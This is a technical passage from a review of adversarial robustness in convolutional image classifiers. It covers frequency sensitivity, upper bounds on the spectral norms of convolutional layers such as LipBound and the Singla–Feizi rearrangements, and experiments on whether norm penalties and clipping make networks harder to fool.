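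The frequencies at which networks are most vulnerable also depend on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) confined attacks on a ResNet-18 to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against ordinarily trained networks. On ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, networks were most vulnerable at low to middle frequencies, both before and after adversarial training. Tsuzuku and Sato had also found ImageNet networks fairly robust to high frequencies. Yin and colleagues found a ResNet-50 sensitive to "all but the lowest frequencies" on ImageNet, which appears to conflict with these results, but their map covers only the lowest 63 by 63 of the 224 by 224 frequencies.

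Maiya and colleagues also measured how much each dataset depends on low frequencies. When they removed 90 per cent of the lowest quarter of the frequencies from the training images, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Networks thus seem to be vulnerable at the frequencies that help them classify. Similarly, but more generally, *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) finds that training makes a network insensitive to directions that do not help tell the classes apart.

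The architecture still matters, because many sets of weights can fit the same training images and the architecture influences which of them training finds. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that small kernels lead networks to learn high-frequency patterns when the data contain useful ones. A kernel that covers only a few pixels cannot limit its response to a narrow band of frequencies, just as a very short sound cannot have a precise pitch. Small kernels therefore tend to spread their response into high frequencies, although some, such as the smoothing kernel, do not amplify them.

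To test this, Caro and colleagues hid a faint pattern in every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class. A network that learns to recognise the patterns can label almost every test image correctly. Without the patterns, linear convolutional networks reached about 42 per cent accuracy. The patterns occupied low, middle or high frequencies, and the researchers adjusted their strength to make each task as hard as possible. The table shows the accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers.

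| Type of layer | Low frequencies | Middle frequencies | High frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution with small kernels | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| Convolution with kernels as large as the image | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Small kernels with different weights at each position | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Fully connected | 100.0 | 46.4 | 41.2 |

Only the convolutional network with small kernels made good use of the middle and high frequencies. The third row shows that, besides having small kernels, the layer must use the same weights at every position. With one hidden layer, the small-kernel network reached only 50.0 and 53.6 per cent, so the effect grows with depth.

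*Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024) reports that on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house-number images, adversarial changes had higher frequencies for networks with small kernels than for networks with image-sized kernels. The results differed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose images contain little useful high-frequency detail. On ImageNet, attacks on convolutional networks used higher frequencies than attacks on vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and have few or no convolutions.

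Changing only the data, only the training method or only the architecture therefore changes the frequencies at which a network is vulnerable. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo reach the same conclusion from the gradients of trained networks in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023). But such a change need not make a network harder to fool. Caro and colleagues (2020) report that larger kernels and vision transformers greatly reduce the bias towards high frequencies but not the overall susceptibility to attack.

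### Robust networks with a frequency preference

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether frequency preference causes robustness. They started from an earlier finding that a ResNet-18 becomes harder to fool if training also pushes its last hidden layer to resemble human brain activity. Recordings from later stages of the visual system produced more robust networks than those from earlier stages. One proposed explanation was that training on the brain data makes the network rely on lower frequencies, as people do.

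The evidence looked excellent at first. Shao and colleagues attacked seven brain-guided networks and four comparison networks, and measured the share of each adversarial change in each frequency band. They then compared these shares with the networks' gains in robustness using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when they are opposite.

| Cycles per image | Correlation with robustness |
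|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

Earlier work had identified the band from 28 to 56 cycles as critical for human object recognition. If relying on this band makes networks robust, training a network to rely on it should help. Shao and colleagues trained new networks without brain data, replacing 30 or 50 per cent of the training images with versions in which they had scrambled the structure outside a chosen band. The attacks confirmed that the networks now relied more on that band.

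Networks trained to prefer the 28 to 56 band became easier to fool, and stronger training made them even easier to fool. Training networks to prefer low frequencies helped a little, but far less than brain guidance did, even though it shifted their frequency use much more. Training for both bands together made networks less robust than the baseline. Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency preference is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations rather than the main reason for the robustness.

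The study tested only one architecture and 50 ImageNet classes. It imposed the preference through the training images, so a preference built into the layers might act differently. It also measured only how an adversarial change's energy is distributed across frequencies. This distribution can be the same for two networks even if one amplifies every frequency twice as much as the other. The result is therefore evidence against frequency preference as the cause of robustness, but it doesn't show whether the total amount of amplification matters.

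## 2019–2021: Toeplitz bounds for zero-padded layers

Testing whether total amplification matters requires a reliable value for each layer's norm. Most networks use zero padding, for which the Fourier algorithm of Sedghi, Gupta and Long can underestimate the norm. Three papers from 2019 to 2021 offered bounds instead, all based on the fact that with zero padding, a layer's norm never exceeds the largest spectral norm of its symbol F(ω1, ω2) over all frequencies.

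### Four ways to rearrange a kernel

The flattened kernel of Miyato and colleagues is quick to compute but underestimates the norm. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Fantastic Four*, arrange the same weights in three further ways and turn all four arrangements into upper bounds. Each position in a kernel holds a small matrix of weights, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. For a 2 by 2 kernel, call these matrices A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row. The four arrangements are

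```
R  =  A  B      S  =  A  C      T  =  A  B  C  D      U  =  A
      C  D            B  D                                  B

C

D
```

T is the flattened kernel. For a kernel of height h and width w, the theorem is

‖W‖ ≤ √(hw) · min(‖R‖, ‖S‖, ‖T‖, ‖U‖),

where W is the matrix of the whole layer. With 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 by 3 kernels, R and S are 192 by 192, T is 64 by 576 and U is 576 by 64, whatever the size of the image.

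The proof looks at one frequency at a time. Moving one column across the kernel multiplies the wave by a complex number p of magnitude 1, and moving one row down multiplies it by another such number, q. Apart from an overall factor of magnitude 1, the symbol of the 2 by 2 kernel is therefore

F = A + pB + qC + pqD.

The same result follows from R. Stacking a vector x of channel amplitudes on top of px gives a vector √2 times as long as x. Multiplying this vector by R gives Ax + pBx on top of Cx + pDx, and multiplies its length by at most ‖R‖. Adding q times the lower half to the upper half then gives Fx, and multiplies the length by at most √2. So ‖F‖ is at most 2‖R‖. For a general kernel, the two factors of √2 become √w and √h. For T, the first step makes hw copies of x and the last step is unnecessary, so the whole factor √(hw) comes from the copying.

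Singla and Feizi state the theorem for circular padding and a stride of one. However, their argument works at every frequency, not only those on the grid, so it bounds the maximum of the symbol and therefore the norm under zero padding. Yi pointed this out in 2020. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama had already proved the bound for T in 2018 by counting overlapping patches, although Singla and Feizi believed they were the first to prove a bound of this kind from the flattened kernel.

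Which arrangement gives the lowest bound depends on the weights, as these 3 by 3 kernels show:

| Layer | 3‖R‖ and 3‖S‖ | 3‖T‖ | 3‖U‖ | True norm on a large image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, nine ones | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| One channel, ones on the diagonal | 3 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 3 |
| One input channel, nine outputs that each copy a different kernel position | 5.20 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| One channel, a single 1 in the centre | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

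None of the four bounds is tight for the last kernel, which copies its input. The factor of 3 allows for a wave that spreads evenly over all nine positions, but this kernel uses only one.

*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* later replaced the four norms with a single number. This is the largest value obtainable by multiplying the array of weights by four unit vectors, one each for the output channels, input channels, rows and columns. Multiplied by √(hw), it also bounds the layer's spectral norm. The bound is always at least as tight as the best of the four arrangements, because the norm of each arrangement is a maximum over a larger set that includes these products of vectors. The vectors must have complex entries because the waves do, and the paper gives an example in which using only real vectors gives a value below the true norm.

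### How much the four bounds overestimate

Singla and Feizi compared their bound with the exact norm for circular padding in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. These are four of its 17 convolutional layers with kernels larger than 1 by 1:

| Layer | Kernel | Lowest bound | From | Exact norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 × 7, 3 to 64 channels | 28.89 | T | 15.92 | 1.81 |
| Second | 3 × 3, 64 to 64 channels | 9.33 | T | 6.01 | 1.55 |
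| Thirteenth | 3 × 3, 256 to 256 channels | 9.17 | U | 7.68 | 1.19 |
| Last | 3 × 3, 512 to 512 channels | 7.60 | U | 7.48 | 1.02 |

In every layer after the first, the ratio of the bound to the exact norm is at most 1.55. These ratios multiply across layers, so over all 17 layers the product of the bounds is about 60 times the product of the exact norms. A certificate built on the product of the bounds would be smaller by the same factor. For random weights, the bound gets looser as the kernel grows. With 64 input and 64 output channels, the ratio rises from 1.38 for 2 by 2 kernels to 2.55 for 7 by 7 kernels.

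The bound is fast to compute because it does not depend on the size of the image. Computing it took about 0.03 seconds for each of the 3 by 3 layers, while the Fourier algorithm took 3 to 16 seconds even when it computed only the largest singular value at each frequency. Power iteration on the convolution itself was as fast as the bound for layers with 64 channels, but took about a second for those with 512.

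Singla and Feizi also wanted a bound that is easy to differentiate, so that training could penalise it. They note that the derivative of the norm with respect to the large matrix W has nonzero entries where W must stay zero, and different entries where W repeats one weight. Adding up the entries that belong to the same weight gives the correct derivative, so this is less of an obstacle than they suggest, but differentiating the norm of R or T is still simpler. Using the bound as a penalty lengthened a training pass over 10,000 large images by 10 per cent, while clipping the singular values more than tripled the time. Both methods raised the accuracy of a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point when training used no weight decay.

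### Yi's correction to the singular values

A bound on the norm leaves out all the other singular values. Yi set out to approximate every one of them for zero padding, starting from the version of the Avram–Parter theorem for matrix-valued symbols. Suppose the layer has r output and s input channels, and let φi(ω1, ω2) be the i-th largest singular value of F at that frequency. Then, for the same test functions G as in the original theorem,

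(1/n²) Σ G(σj) → (1/4π²) ∫∫ Σ G(φi(ω1, ω2)) dω1 dω2

as the side n of the image grows. The sum on the left runs over all the singular values of the layer, and the one on the right over i from 1 to the smaller of r and s. On a large image, the singular values therefore fall into groups of n², one for each i, and each group is distributed like the values of φi.

Singla and Feizi had justified their use of circular padding with an earlier result that bounds the approximation error by a multiple of 1/n. Yi objected that this result covers only symmetric matrices, and trained kernels are rarely symmetric.

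The Fourier algorithm reads each φi at evenly spaced frequencies. Yi keeps the curve but reads it at different points, and the difference kernel (−1, 2, −1) on four samples shows why this helps. Its symbol, 2 − 2cos(ω), lies below the level

Q(u) = 2 − 2cos(πu)

for a share u of all frequencies. Q is called the quantile function of the symbol. The true singular values with zero padding are 0.38, 1.38, 2.62 and 3.62, which are exactly Q(1/5), Q(2/5), Q(3/5) and Q(4/5). Circular padding gives 0, 2, 2 and 4 instead.

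There is no known formula for Q for a trained layer, so Yi's algorithm estimates it. The algorithm computes the singular values for circular padding, sorts each group, and interpolates linearly between neighbouring values. It then evaluates the estimated Q at n² slightly shifted points.

Yi states a theorem that each singular value lies within a constant multiple of 1/n of its group's quantile function Q, but this cannot be true of every kernel. For a layer that shifts an n×n image one pixel to the right, Q is 1 everywhere, but with zero padding n of the n² singular values are zero, one for each pixel pushed off the edge. The error for those n values is 1, regardless of image size. The weaker statement about averages still holds, because n errors of size 1 among n² values average to 1/n.

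Yi tested the method on four layers from GoogLeNet and a small ResNet, with images of 10 by 10 pixels. The corrected singular values were closer to the true ones than the circular-padding values were. Yi calls the improvement "moderate", but it took almost no extra computation. The correction mainly improved the largest singular value for a layer early in training, and the smaller ones once the network was well trained. The corrected norm is still an estimate that may be above or below the true value, so it cannot support a certificate.

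Yi gives three upper bounds on the norm. The first is the bound from R and S. The second takes, at each frequency, the largest column sum and the largest row sum of the magnitudes in F, and bounds ‖F‖ by the square root of their product. The third adds the spectral norms of the matrices at the kernel's positions, so for a 2 by 2 kernel it is ‖A‖ + ‖B‖ + ‖C‖ + ‖D‖. For layers of a trained ResNet-18, the table gives the ratio of each bound to the norm for circular padding.

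| Kernel | R and S | Row and column sums | Sum over positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 3 to 64 channels | 3.00 | 2.14 | 4.33 |
| 3 × 3, 64 to 64 channels | 1.63 | 3.21 | 2.20 |
| 3 × 3, 256 to 256 channels | 1.27 | 4.66 | 1.56 |
| 3 × 3, 512 to 512 channels | 1.13 | 4.51 | 1.26 |

For the widest layers, the sum over positions is nearly as tight as the first bound, and in the last row it took 0.29 seconds to compute, compared with 7.2 seconds for the first bound. With a single channel, this sum is just the sum of the weights' absolute values. For the kernel with 4 in the centre and −1 on each side, it gives exactly 8, which is the true norm on a large image, while the best of the four rearrangements gives 13.3.

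### LipBound

Araujo and colleagues aimed for a bound that is both quick and almost exact. A layer with one output channel and c input channels has a symbol with a single row, f1 to fc. The spectral norm of a single row is its length, so the bound by the symbol becomes

‖W‖ ≤ max √(|f1|² + … + |fc|²),

where the maximum is over all pairs of frequencies. They prove this with their extension of Widom's identity to images.

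For several output channels they do not take the spectral norm of the whole symbol. Instead they bound each output channel separately and combine the results with a general fact about matrices placed side by side or on top of each other: the squared norm of the whole is at most the sum of the squared norms of the parts. Writing fij for the symbol from input channel j to output channel i, this gives the bound they call LipBound:

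‖W‖ ≤ √( Σi max Σj |fij|² ).

This step can loosen the bound in two ways. One is that the output channels may reach their maximum responses at different frequencies. For example, suppose two output channels apply the kernels (1, 2, 1)/4 and (−1, 2, −1)/4 to the same input. The first responds most to a constant signal and the second to an alternating one, each with a maximum factor of 1. No signal gets the full response from both, and the true norm on a long signal is 1. LipBound adds the squares of the two maxima and takes the square root, which gives √2.

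The second loss occurs even when all the peaks share a frequency, because different output channels may respond to different patterns of input channels. A layer that copies each of its 64 channels unchanged has norm 1. Each output channel also has norm 1, so LipBound gives √64 = 8. This is the worst case for 64 output channels, because no output channel can have a larger norm than the symbol as a whole. In general, LipBound exceeds the symbol's maximum by a factor of at most the square root of the number of output channels.

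Ordinary layers can come fairly close to this worst case. The average of Σj |fij|² over all frequencies equals the sum of the squared weights that feed output channel i. Since a maximum is never below an average, LipBound is at least the square root of the sum of all the squared weights in the layer. Singla and Feizi took measurements on random kernels with 64 input and 64 output channels. They drew each weight from a normal distribution with variance 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of weights.

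| Kernel | Norm, circular padding | Best of four rearrangements | LipBound is at least about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 32.0 | 44.2 | 128 |
| 3 × 3 | 48.8 | 82.7 | 192 |
| 5 × 5 | 82.4 | 177.3 | 320 |
| 7 × 7 | 116.1 | 296.2 | 448 |

For these layers, LipBound is about four times the norm and looser than the bound from the rearranged kernels. Trained weights are not random, so the gap may be smaller in a trained network. As a training penalty, LipBound may also act partly like weight decay, which penalises the same sum of squares.

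### Searching for the peak of the symbol

Computing LipBound still requires maximizing a function of two frequencies. Such problems are NP-hard in general, but here the function has only two variables and varies slowly. Araujo and colleagues found that a simple grid search worked better than more sophisticated methods. The search evaluates the function at S equally spaced frequencies along each axis, S² points in all, and keeps the largest value.

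The true peak may lie between grid points, so the largest sampled value can be too low. A theorem by Pfister and Bresler limits the error. If a kernel of width s has degree d, meaning s/2 rounded down, then

true maximum ≤ largest sampled value · 1/(1 − 2d/S).

A 3 by 3 kernel has d = 1. With S = 10, the value Araujo and colleagues used in training, the factor is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. For a 7 by 7 kernel on the same grid, it is 2.5. A finer grid brings the factor closer to one, but the computation grows with the square of S. Reducing the factor to 1.02 for a 3 by 3 kernel requires S = 100, which means evaluating 10,000 frequencies instead of 100.

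For an S by S image, the Fourier algorithm samples the symbol at S² equally spaced frequencies. LipBound's grid search with S = 10 does the same, so for one output channel it computes the norm that the layer would have on a 10 by 10 image with circular padding. The correction factor is needed to turn this norm into a guaranteed upper bound for zero padding. The factor also works for many output channels if the search uses the spectral norm of the whole symbol, which would avoid both of LipBound's losses.

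### Ratios below one

Araujo and colleagues first measured the gap between LipBound and the true norm as the image grew. For a kernel they describe as 6 × 3 × 3, the gap was 0.012 on a 50 by 50 image and below 0.0004 on a 224 by 224 image. They then compared four methods on 20 kernels from a trained network. The table gives the average ratio of each method's result to the true norm with zero padding, and the time in milliseconds.

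| Method | 1 × 3 × 3, ratio | Time | 32 × 3 × 3, ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier algorithm, circular padding | 0.431 ± 0.042 | 1,088 | 0.666 ± 0.123 | 1,729 |
| Four rearrangements | 1.293 ± 0.126 | 1.90 | 1.441 ± 0.188 | 1.90 |
| Power iteration, 10 rounds | 0.973 ± 0.006 | 4.30 | 0.972 ± 0.004 | 4.93 |
| LipBound | 0.992 ± 0.012 | 0.49 | 0.984 ± 0.021 | 0.63 |

Across all the convolutional layers of 17 well-known networks, LipBound was between 4 and 12 times as fast as ten rounds of power iteration. For ResNet-152, it took 159 milliseconds instead of 1,374. Power iteration has to process a whole image in every round, while LipBound needs only the weights.

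LipBound is an upper bound, so its ratio to the true norm should never be below 1, yet both averages are. The experiments probably left out the correction factor. The algorithm as printed returns the largest sampled value without applying the factor, and so does the version in Araujo's 2021 thesis. Errors in the true norms could hardly explain the ratios. According to the thesis, those norms come from an iterative method, which would tend to underestimate them and so raise the ratios.

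The shrinking gap supports the same conclusion. With the factor of 1.25, the result would normally stay well above the true norm for images of any size, but it came within 0.0004 of it. A much finer grid could also have produced that curve, since its correction factor would be close to one.

If the experiments used S = 10, restoring the factor raises LipBound's average ratios to 1.24 and 1.23. These are still lower than the four rearrangements' ratios of 1.29 and 1.44, but only slightly for a single channel. Without the factor, LipBound is a fast and accurate estimate, which may be enough for a training penalty but is not enough for a certificate.

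The table also doesn't test the step to many output channels. Its kernels have three dimensions instead of four, so they connect one output channel to 1 or 32 input channels (or the reverse, which has the same norm). The simpler theorem applies to such kernels, and neither of the two losses can occur. The near-perfect accuracy that Araujo and colleagues report therefore does not carry over to ordinary layers, which have dozens or hundreds of input and output channels.

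### An implausible result for circular padding

The first row of the table, where the Fourier algorithm returns 43 per cent of the true norm, is even stranger. If that figure were right, the algorithm would be useless for zero-padded layers. Araujo attributes the gap to the treatment of the edges, but the edges cannot have so large an effect.

Pfister and Bresler's theorem rules it out. On an n by n image, the Fourier algorithm samples the symbol at n frequencies along each axis, so for a 3 by 3 kernel its result is at least 1 − 2/n times the symbol's maximum. That maximum is at least the true norm with zero padding, so the ratio of the Fourier result to the true norm must be at least 0.8 on a 10 by 10 image and 0.94 on a 32 by 32 image. An average ratio of 0.431 is possible only if the image is no larger than 3 by 3, and 0.666 only if it is no larger than 5 by 5. Running times of more than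 a second suggest much larger images.

The row is also hard to reconcile with LipBound's results. For one output channel, the two methods evaluate the same function, and the Fourier algorithm uses a finer grid than LipBound whenever the image is larger than 10 by 10. If the side of the image is a multiple of 10, the Fourier grid includes every frequency in LipBound's grid, so the Fourier result cannot be lower than LipBound's.

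Other measurements agree with the theory. Yi found that only a moderate improvement over circular padding was possible on 10 by 10 images. Van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl found almost no difference between zero and circular padding at 32 by 32.

The single-channel result may come from a programming error. It is 0.431 ± 0.042, and both the value and the spread are exactly a third of those for the four rearrangements, 1.293 ± 0.126. For a single 3 by 3 kernel, the best rearrangement gives three times the spectral norm of the kernel read as a 3 by 3 matrix. The program meant to run the Fourier algorithm thus seems to have returned the norm of that small matrix. Araujo and colleagues had translated the code from TensorFlow to PyTorch, which stores the dimensions of a kernel in a different order, so the translated code may have computed singular values along the wrong dimensions. This does not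 explain the figure for 32 channels, which is not a third of the corresponding result for the rearrangements. But both figures conflict with the theory, and neither is good evidence against using circular padding as an approximation.

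## 2018–2026: Do smaller layer norms make networks harder to fool?

Lowering the norms of a network's layers lowers the product bound but doesn't necessarily make the network harder to fool. The direct test is to train similar networks with and without a limit on the norms and then attack them. Some attacks change each colour value by at most a set amount, often 8 on the 0–255 scale, while others limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. Any attack can miss the most damaging change, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robustness, as *LiST* (2026) points out.

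### Norm penalties added to adversarial training

Adversarial training often protects new images much less well than the training images. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2019) related this gap to the network's Lipschitz constant, and combined adversarial training with spectral normalisation to reduce it. They ran power iteration on the convolution itself, not on the flattened kernel. They argue that small norms help a defence learned on the training images carry over to new ones. This does not imply that small norms protect a network never trained on attacks.

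Araujo and colleagues tested the same combination with LipBound, their Toeplitz bound on a layer's norm. They penalised the logarithm of the product bound, computed as the sum of the logarithms of the layers' bounds. The penalty included batch normalisation but not the last layer. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with projected gradient descent (200 steps, 10 restarts) and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses an optimiser to search for small image changes that cause misclassification. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

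| Training | No change | 8 steps per value | Length 0.6 | Length 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 86.4 | 42.6 | 47.7 | 33.4 |
| Adversarial, penalty by power iteration | 78.8 | 43.4 | 52.1 | 41.9 |
| Adversarial, penalty by LipBound | 80.8 | 45.7 | 54.7 | 43.8 |

LipBound raised accuracy against changes of 8 steps by 3.1 percentage points but lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 5.6 points. The gains were larger against attacks with a Euclidean limit, as we would expect from a penalty on spectral norms. But adversarial training against larger changes can also increase robustness while reducing accuracy on unchanged images, and the table doesn't include a network trained that way for comparison. On CIFAR-100, accuracy similarly rose from 19.9 to 21.5 per cent against changes of 8 steps and fell from 59.1 to 55.2 per cent on unchanged images.

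The gains on ImageNet are smaller, but they are harder to explain as a trade between accuracy on unchanged images and resistance to attack, because both improved. With the stronger of two penalties, a ResNet-101's accuracy rose from 50.9 to 51.9 per cent on unchanged images, from 11.8 to 12.3 per cent against changes of 8 steps, and from 16.8 to 20.4 per cent against changes of length 2.

It is less clear that reducing the spectral norm caused the improvement. In layers with many output channels, power iteration follows the true norm more closely than LipBound does, yet the penalty based on power iteration helped less. LipBound may have helped partly because it acts somewhat like weight decay.

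### Clipping with and without batch normalisation

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, setting a target norm of 1 for every convolutional and fully connected layer. They limited the norms using their own FastClip method and several earlier ones, then repeated the experiment without batch normalisation. In the table, PGD is projected gradient descent with 50 steps and CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack.

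| Method | With batch norm: no change | PGD | CW | Without: no change | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 94.8 | 22.2 | 13.9 | – | – | – |
| Miyato and colleagues | 94.8 | 23.5 | 16.7 | 88.8 | 35.2 | 48.5 |
| Gouk and colleagues | 90.0 | 16.1 | 18.8 | 19.8 | 14.7 | 12.6 |
| FastClip | 95.3 | 24.5 | 24.3 | 92.1 | 41.4 | 56.3 |

With batch normalisation, FastClip raised accuracy under PGD by only 2.3 points, because the normalisation offset much of the clipping. Without it, the clipped network was far more accurate under both attacks. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD was 15 per cent for the original network, 48 per cent with clipping, and 79 per cent with clipping and no batch normalisation.

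These numbers support the idea that total amplification matters, but the comparison lacks an unclipped network without batch normalisation. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues cite earlier findings that batch normalisation makes networks easier to fool, so removing it may account for part of the gain. They also could not train a larger architecture, Deep Layer Aggregation, without batch normalisation.

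A layer norm of 1 is not enough to make a network harder to fool. The method of Gouk and colleagues scales down all of a layer's singular values together, and without batch normalisation the scaled network hardly learned to classify. It got 80 per cent of unchanged images wrong, so it could not do well under attack.

### Liang and Huang's evidence against small norms

The most direct challenge comes from *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2021), which mainly uses two norms that are easier to compute than the spectral norm. The ∞-norm of a layer is the most that any one output value can change when every input value changes by at most 1, so it suits attacks that limit the change to each colour value. The 1-norm is the largest possible sum of absolute changes in the outputs when the absolute changes in the inputs add up to 1.

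For a matrix, the ∞-norm is the largest sum of absolute values in a row, and the 1-norm is the largest such sum in a column. A row of a convolutional layer's matrix contains all the weights that feed one output channel. The ∞-norm is therefore

max over output channels i of Σ |K(i, j, k, l)|,

where K(i, j, k, l) is the weight from input channel j to output channel i at position (k, l) of the kernel, and the sum runs over j, k and l. With a stride of one, the 1-norm swaps the roles of the input and output channels. With a stride of two, each input value meets only every second row and column of the kernel, so the 1-norm is the largest sum over one such group of weights. For the kernel (−1, 2, −1) with a stride of one, both norms are 4.

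The formulas are exact for zero padding if the kernel fits inside the image, and they require only additions. For a 3 by 3 layer with 256 input and 512 output channels, 100 computations of the ∞-norm took 0.009 seconds. Power iteration took 59 seconds and the Fourier algorithm took 490 seconds.

Liang and Huang trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, with the singular value clipping of Sedghi, Gupta and Long, and with "norm decay", a penalty on the 1-norm or the ∞-norm. They did not use adversarial training here. Changes of 4 brightness steps reduced every network's accuracy to about zero, so they compared the networks under changes of a single step. They chose these changes with AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. The table gives each method's accuracy under attack at the strictest of its four settings and at the best of the four.

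| Network | No limit | Weight decay: strictest | Best | Clipping: strictest | Best | ∞-norm penalty: strictest | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 48.8 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 40.9 | 35.2 | 43.2 | 20.0 | 38.9 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 37.0 | 30.5 | 37.4 | 28.6 | 37.6 |
| RegNetX | 34.8 | 23.7 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 29.0 | 23.2 | 30.6 |

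The strictest setting made every network easier to fool. Liang and Huang describe the loss of robustness as slight, but it was 17 points for the ResNet with the ∞-norm penalty. Milder settings sometimes helped a little. Most of the limits also improved accuracy on unchanged images, so the methods worked as regularisers.

They then trained the same four architectures with three kinds of adversarial training and computed the ∞-norms of the layers. The robust networks had norms as large as or larger than those of the ordinary networks, especially in the ResNet and the SENet. So a network can be much more robust even when its layer norms are large.

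### How far the result carries over

The ∞-norm and the spectral norm can differ greatly. Liang and Huang argue that matrix norms are equivalent, because each is at most a fixed multiple of any other, but the multiples in their inequalities grow with the size of the matrix. The structure of a convolution gives tighter limits. For a 3 by 3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels and a stride of one, the ∞-norm can be anywhere from an eighth of the spectral norm to 24 times as large. Adversarial training could therefore raise the ∞-norms of the layers while their spectral norms fall.

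Singular value clipping, which targets the spectral norm, had mixed results. A cap of 1.5 raised the ResNet's accuracy under attack from 37.0 to 43.2 per cent, but all four caps tested made VGG-11 and RegNetX easier to fool. This is evidence against the simple claim that lowering spectral norms makes networks more robust.

Batch normalisation weakens that evidence. The standard versions of ResNet, SENet and RegNet use it, but Liang and Huang's formulas cover only convolutional and fully connected layers. If batch normalisation restores the amplification that clipping removes, the experiment does not test networks that amplify less. Batch normalisation also cancels any rescaling of the kernel before it, which makes the norms of the adversarially trained networks hard to interpret.

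Liang and Huang's theoretical argument doesn't depend on these details. For large layer norms to make a network easy to fool, they would have to give the whole network a large Lipschitz constant, and that would have to mean the output changes steeply close to real images. Either step can fail. The first fails, for example, if two hidden units both compute ReLU(1000x) and the output layer multiplies each by 1000 and subtracts one from the other. Each layer has a norm of about 1,414, but the output is always zero, so the network's Lipschitz constant is zero.

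For the second step, suppose one class has x = 0 and the other x = 1, and the network's output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0.499 and x = 0.501. The Lipschitz constant is 500. The output must move by 0.5 to change the label, so the constant guarantees only that changes to x smaller than 0.001 are harmless, but an attacker actually has to move x by 0.5. Liang and Huang prove more generally that if points of different classes are more than 2ε apart, some network classifies all of them correctly under every change of size ε, and its Lipschitz constant can be as large as we like.

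They suggest that limiting the norms leaves a network less freedom to be flat near the images, because it must still fit the labels. For example, no function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can fit 1/x between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches 4 in magnitude. This example applies to fitting numbers but has little bearing on fitting labels, because dividing all the scores by 4 divides the slope by 4 without changing any label.

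The same scaling explains why a norm penalty alone may achieve so little, since the penalty can shrink the gap between the top two scores along with the Lipschitz constant. Liang and Huang did not train any network for a large gap. In 2018, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama trained one that way, and it resisted attacks far better than a network with only a spectral norm penalty.

*LiST* identifies a related problem with fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1, as many networks built for certification do. Training losses often multiply the scores by a factor called the temperature, which implicitly changes the Lipschitz constant. If the factor is 10, a network limited to a constant of 1 trains like one limited to 10. Two experiments with the same cap on the norms can therefore differ greatly in how strongly the loss pushes the network to widen the gaps between scores.

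### Product bounds and measured amplification

Zou, Balan and Singh measured how much the product bound overstates amplification in two trained networks. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, they compared the bound with the largest ratio of output distance to input distance among a million random pairs of ImageNet photographs. They took the output from the last convolutional layer, before any fully connected layers.

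| Quantity | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 2,510 | 9.67 × 10¹² |
| Largest ratio among pairs | 0.00732 | 0.0484 |
| Largest ratio with the ReLUs removed | 0.0908 | 1,100 |
| Largest local constant at 500 photographs | 1.44 | – |

The local constants in the last row of the table are a better comparison for AlexNet's bound than the pairs, which, taken at face value, put it about 340,000 times too high. Two random photographs are far apart, and the line between them is unlikely to follow the direction that the network stretches most. The local constant at a photograph is the largest singular value of the network's Jacobian there, so it measures how much the network can amplify a tiny change to that photograph. For AlexNet, it was between about 0.2 and 1.6.

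The product bound is about 1,700 times the local constant of 1.44. The bound is probably too low by a factor of four, because Zou and colleagues used Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 formula for the first layer, and that formula has the wrong divisor.

A local constant near 1 is about 200 times the largest ratio for pairs of photographs. AlexNet greatly shrinks the differences between photographs, so a change that keeps its length can be large by comparison. The factor of 200 is somewhat exaggerated, because the ratio for the most stretched direction falls as the change gets longer. Even so, Zou and colleagues fooled AlexNet by moving 50 photographs, each along its own most stretched direction. The changes were around 1,000 long on the 0–255 scale, or roughly two and a half brightness steps per colour value.

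The most stretched direction varied a lot between photographs. The local constants were also clearly smaller for images of pure noise than for photographs of one kind of fish. A product of layer norms cannot reflect either difference, because it is the same for every input.

### Adversarial training as a penalty at the data

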